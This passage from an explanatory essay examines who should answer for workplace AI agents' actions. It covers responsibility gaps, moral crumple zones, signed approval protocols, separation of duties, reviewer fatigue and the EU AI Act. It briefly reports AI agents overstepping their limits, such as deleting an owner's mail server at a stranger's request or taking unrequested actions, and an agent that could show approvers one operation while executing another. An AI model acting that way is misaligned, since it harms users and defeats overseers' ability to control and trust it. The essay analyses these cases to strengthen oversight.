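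Software can't answer in this sense. An agent can produce an explanation, but it has no money to pay compensation and loses nothing if it is wrong. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an agent with no identifiable human owner, where searching for someone responsible may be futile. That could happen on the open internet, but Priya's employer controls the accounts its agents run under. The company would still be answerable even if everyone who had worked on the licence agent had left.

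Since a company can be accountable, the argument needs its third premise to show that the accountable party must be a named person. That premise has some support, because a name tells Lena whom to phone. But Priya, the person named, can't compensate Lena for lost work or hire another technician.

Kolhe cites a Canadian case as evidence that companies need a trail to a responsible human. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. However, the tribunal didn't need a trail to a responsible human to find the airline liable.

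The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than Kolhe's: each action should be traceable to a person who must respond, and to an organisation that pays for and fixes what that person cannot.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias used the Mars vehicle to introduce a broader problem with machines that learn while in use. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. This arrangement breaks down when the machine learns while in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behavior.

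Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over the machine's action to justly take responsibility for it.

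The licence agent's language model usually doesn't learn while it works, but the text it reads can change its behaviour in a similar way. Tomas can predict what the agent will do when it follows a 90-day rule, but not when its instruction calls for judgement.

However, he can predict that such an agent will sometimes be wrong, and the company still chose to run it. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He also argues that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as planetary exploration. Priya's company can't use that defence, because it could review its licences by hand or with a fixed rule.

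Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. The person caused the harm.
2. The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

A person can be accountable without being at fault. Kiener's main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology. Kiener says this argument isn't conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what people owe each other after such accidents.

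By this test, Priya and Tomas are probably both answerable to Lena, because each contributed to the withdrawal and each had a duty to guard against taking programs from people who need them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another case in which two people might be answerable. An agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. The person who asked and the owner, who had set no access controls, both contributed to the deletion.

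Kiener's account closes the gap for explanations, but it leaves Lena with several people to call and no rule for choosing between them. A company solves that practical problem by naming one accountable owner in advance, though this doesn't settle who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) similarly separate gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability, and add a gap in "active responsibility", which concerns people's ability and willingness to prevent harm.

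### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the design of the control room misled them and that managers had ignored the clogged filters that started the accident.

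In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The crash killed all 228 people on board, and American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

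The technician is the most likely crumple zone in Lena's case. They removed her program and their name is beside the change, but the task may not have shown them when she last used it. Priya could also become one if the agent acts under her identity. *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* (Slocum, 2026), an article for IBM, warns that agents which reuse a person's access token shift liability onto people "who never approved the action".

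Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already established the cause when the story became public. Priya's company should likewise finish tracing a task before it tells anyone who was at fault. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often blame falls on the wrong person.

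*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes eliminating the crumple zone by placing all responsibility on the people who configure an agent. They would be strictly liable, which means liable without proof of fault. This would protect the technician, but it could make Tomas the new crumple zone, because he wrote the instructions but didn't decide how many people would check the results.

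### When it is fair to name someone

Matthias makes control and knowledge conditions of responsibility. For a person who has to answer for an agent, three things follow:

- **Authority.** The person can decide what the agent may do and whether it runs.
- **Knowledge.** The person knows what the agent does and learns about problems in time to act.
- **Means.** The person can stop the agent and reverse what it has done, or get someone to do so promptly.

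The last condition is easy to overlook. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the power to stop an agent, withdraw its tools and roll back its actions, because otherwise they can approve work but can't meaningfully intervene in it.

| Person | Authority over the agent | Knowledge | Means to stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Turns the trigger on and off | Knows the 90-day rule but hasn't seen the list | Can disable the agent and hold its tasks |
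| Tomas | Writes the instructions | Knows how the agent works, not who needs which program | Can correct the agent |
| Technician | None | Sees one task at a time | Can pause that task |
| Finance director | Approved the savings project | Knows the budget, not the agent | Can end the project |

Priya comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but her knowledge is weak. If she could have read the nightly list and chose not to, it is fair to blame her for missing an obvious mistake. If the company gave her no list, or no time to read it, whoever made that decision deserves more of the blame.

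The company can often supply a missing condition cheaply. For instance, it could hold each withdrawn licence for 14 days before giving it to someone else, so that Priya could give Lena her program back the same morning. If the company can't supply the condition, it should name someone more senior who can.

These conditions limit blame and punishment more than they limit the duty to respond. Even if the agent fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, Priya still owes Lena an explanation and should try to get her licence back.

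### Approving an action before it happens

Companies usually try to supply the missing knowledge and control by having a person approve each action. Matthias doubted that this could work in general. One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He wrote that if every such machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The licence agent is an easier case, because checking ten proposed withdrawals takes much less time than searching every licence in the company.

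Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which delegates some of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which explicitly confirms a sensitive operation. Priya's decision in January to let the agent open withdrawal tasks was a grant. Confirming Lena's withdrawal in particular would be an approval.

ServiceNow's version of this is supervised mode, in which a person must approve a tool's action before it runs. A builder sets the mode for each tool, so Tomas could let the licence agent read records freely and supervise only the tool that creates tasks. ServiceNow recommends the mode for agents that can perform sensitive or critical actions. Its instructions on access control don't cover who receives the approval request when a trigger starts the agent at 02:00. Tomas should test who receives it, and check that Lena's licence stays unchanged if nobody responds.

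An approval is only useful if the system then does what the person approved. The agent might show Priya a summary that mentions Lena's licence and send the platform an instruction about Tomas's. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that binds each approval to one exact operation. It is meant for agents that need a secret, such as a password or an access key, to act on another system. For Lena's licence, it would work like this:

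1. The agent proposes an operation in a standard form, such as "withdraw licence 4471 from Lena".
2. Priya reviews the operation on her own device.
3. If she agrees, her device signs a grant that contains a hash of the operation and a fresh value that works only once. The grant also carries a key that unlocks the secret.
4. A separate program, the custodian, checks the grant, unlocks the secret and carries out the operation.
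5. The agent receives the result but never the secret.

Priya in effect signs the pair (H(o), r), where H is the hash function, o is the operation and r is the fresh value. If an agent changes "Lena" to "Tomas", H(o) changes, so the signature no longer matches and the custodian refuses. The agent can't reuse the approval the next day because r works only once.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that the protocol meets six of them under standard assumptions. The seventh, which protects the secret while it is in the custodian's memory, needs special hardware. Their implementation adds less than a millisecond to each call, so almost all of the delay comes from waiting for Priya.

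The proofs don't cover the human authorizer's judgement, so an attacker who controls the agent can still propose a harmful operation and hope she approves it. The protocol also lets another agent act as the authorizer if that agent holds authority from further up a chain, so a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a human looked at the operation.

An ordinary approval record has a similar weakness, because it shows that someone with authority clicked a button but not what that person understood. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied 121 documents on four AI coding tools, including product manuals and contract terms. The terms make users responsible for checking an agent's output, but they found no documented record that would show a user had done so.

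### Who may approve Priya's request

Separation of duties means that no single person may control every step of a sensitive process. In particular, the person who requests something may not approve it. Having a second person look at the request catches honest mistakes, and fraud is harder because two people have to take part.

If Priya asks for Lena's licence to be withdrawn and an agent running as Priya approves the request, the approval shouldn't count as a second opinion. Under ServiceNow's dynamic user setting, the requester and approver would have the same username, so a rule that compares usernames would reject the approval.

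If the agent had its own account, the same rule would let the approval through, which is the loophole that GitLab closes for code changes. The company therefore needs to compare the people behind the accounts. If C(x) is the set of people who can direct account x, then requester r and approver a are independent only if:

C(r) ∩ C(a) = ∅

The symbol ∅ means that nobody is in both sets. Priya can direct both her own account and an agent that takes her instructions, so this pair fails. If the condition were applied literally, every pair would fail, because a platform administrator can change any account. A company would have to leave administrators out of the comparison and have someone else review their changes.

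An approving agent that belongs to another team could pass this test and might catch mistakes that Priya misses, but it would still be an automatic check. Farrag and Saber found that the coding tool Cursor's documentation describes an agent that can approve code changes below a risk threshold set by a person, while Cursor's terms leave the user responsible for the code. A company that lets agents approve requests should record those approvals as automatic, so that nobody later assumes a person read the request.

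### Three hundred approvals a day

Human approval also takes time. If n requests arrive each day and each takes t seconds, the work in hours is n × t / 3,600. Thirty agents that each propose ten actions a night would produce 300 requests. At 90 seconds each:

300 × 90 / 3,600 = 7.5 hours

That is a full working day. The licence agent's ten requests would take 15 minutes, which Priya can manage. With an hour a day for approvals, she could handle 40 requests, or four agents of this size.

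In practice, people who face many requests spend much less than 90 seconds on each. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, 300 approvals would take 40 minutes, but the people in the experiment let many unwanted actions through.

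*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The company could also let software handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. Priya might let software approve the withdrawal of any licence idle for more than a year and review the other requests herself. A 14-day reserve period would make mistaken automatic approvals easy to correct.

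### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

In Yan's study, 113 participants who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of these actions, while those who saw only the actions a model referred to them blocked 53.9%.

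A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They mostly chose "ask me" as their rule, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported high control.

These figures probably overstate how often people made mistakes. The extra action participants approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. The accounts and money were also imaginary, so participants had little reason to be careful.

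*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used errors that were harder to excuse. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, but the instructions had warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

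Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, but these percentages are rough because the group included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. For Priya's company, the results suggest that approvers need to know which programs people use, and that a quick, confident approval is weak evidence of a proper check.

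*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's work on 12 people. The display showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps had looked reasonable.

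*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had more success in reducing a different mistake, which is approving an action that looks harmless until the reviewer knows what came before it. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers that history. Summarizing the action's likely consequence seemed to help further, though how much is uncertain. The summary should link to its evidence, because reviewers may trust a confidently worded summary that is wrong. On Priya's screen, each request should therefore show the date of last use, any exemption for the department and what Lena would lose.

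Approvers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the share of code by GitHub's Copilot agent that 241 reviewers approved rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. The agent might have improved, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that habit was the more likely explanation. Some people stop approving actions individually. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't state what the action would do.

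*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals become a formality, the agent is in effect more independent than company policy states. The paper recommends measuring how long approvers take and how often they reject or edit a request. It also suggests mixing in test requests that contain a deliberate mistake, which the system blocks before they take effect. Priya's company could include a few requests to withdraw licences that people had used the day before. If she approves them, the company should reduce her load or improve the screen before it blames her for missing a real mistake.

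Occasional tests may not keep people alert for long. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from six people, so the real drop may be smaller.

### What the law requires

The two laws most often cited in this debate give duties to particular people and also hold the organisation responsible, but neither requires a company to trace every agent action to a named human.

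The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies with publicly traded securities in the United States. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the company's annual and quarterly reports. They must also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting each year, and auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion. Under section 906, an officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

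These controls cover anything that could make the financial statements wrong, including agents. Kolhe argues that an agent that posts accounting entries through a shared account could be a material weakness, a flaw that could let a serious error in the financial statements go unnoticed. The licence agent posts no entries, but a refund agent that claimed money from suppliers might. Separation of duties is a standard control for complying with the Act, though the Act doesn't prescribe it by name.

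The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and staff management. According to Kolhe, these requirements take full effect on 2 December 2027. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

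Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to the conditions for naming Priya fairly. The organisation must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but that minimum is too short to preserve the record of Priya's January grant.

| Rule | Duty on particular people | Duty on the organisation |
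|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 906 | The chief executive and chief financial officer certify reports | File accurate reports |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | None beyond management as a group | Assess financial controls every year |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 (logs) | None in most cases | Use a system that can keep logs, and retain them |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (oversight) | The people assigned must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Choose, train and support them |

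For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the AI Act requires the log to name whoever verified a result. Normally, at least two people must confirm the result before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the organisation must assign people to oversight but doesn't have to put their names on each action. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Kolhe.

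The licence agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because it decides who keeps a program rather than who gets hired, promoted or dismissed. That could change if the company used the same records of when people open their programs to evaluate their performance. Otherwise, the Act's high-risk rules don't require Priya's company to put her name on Lena's task, though the company can still make that its policy.
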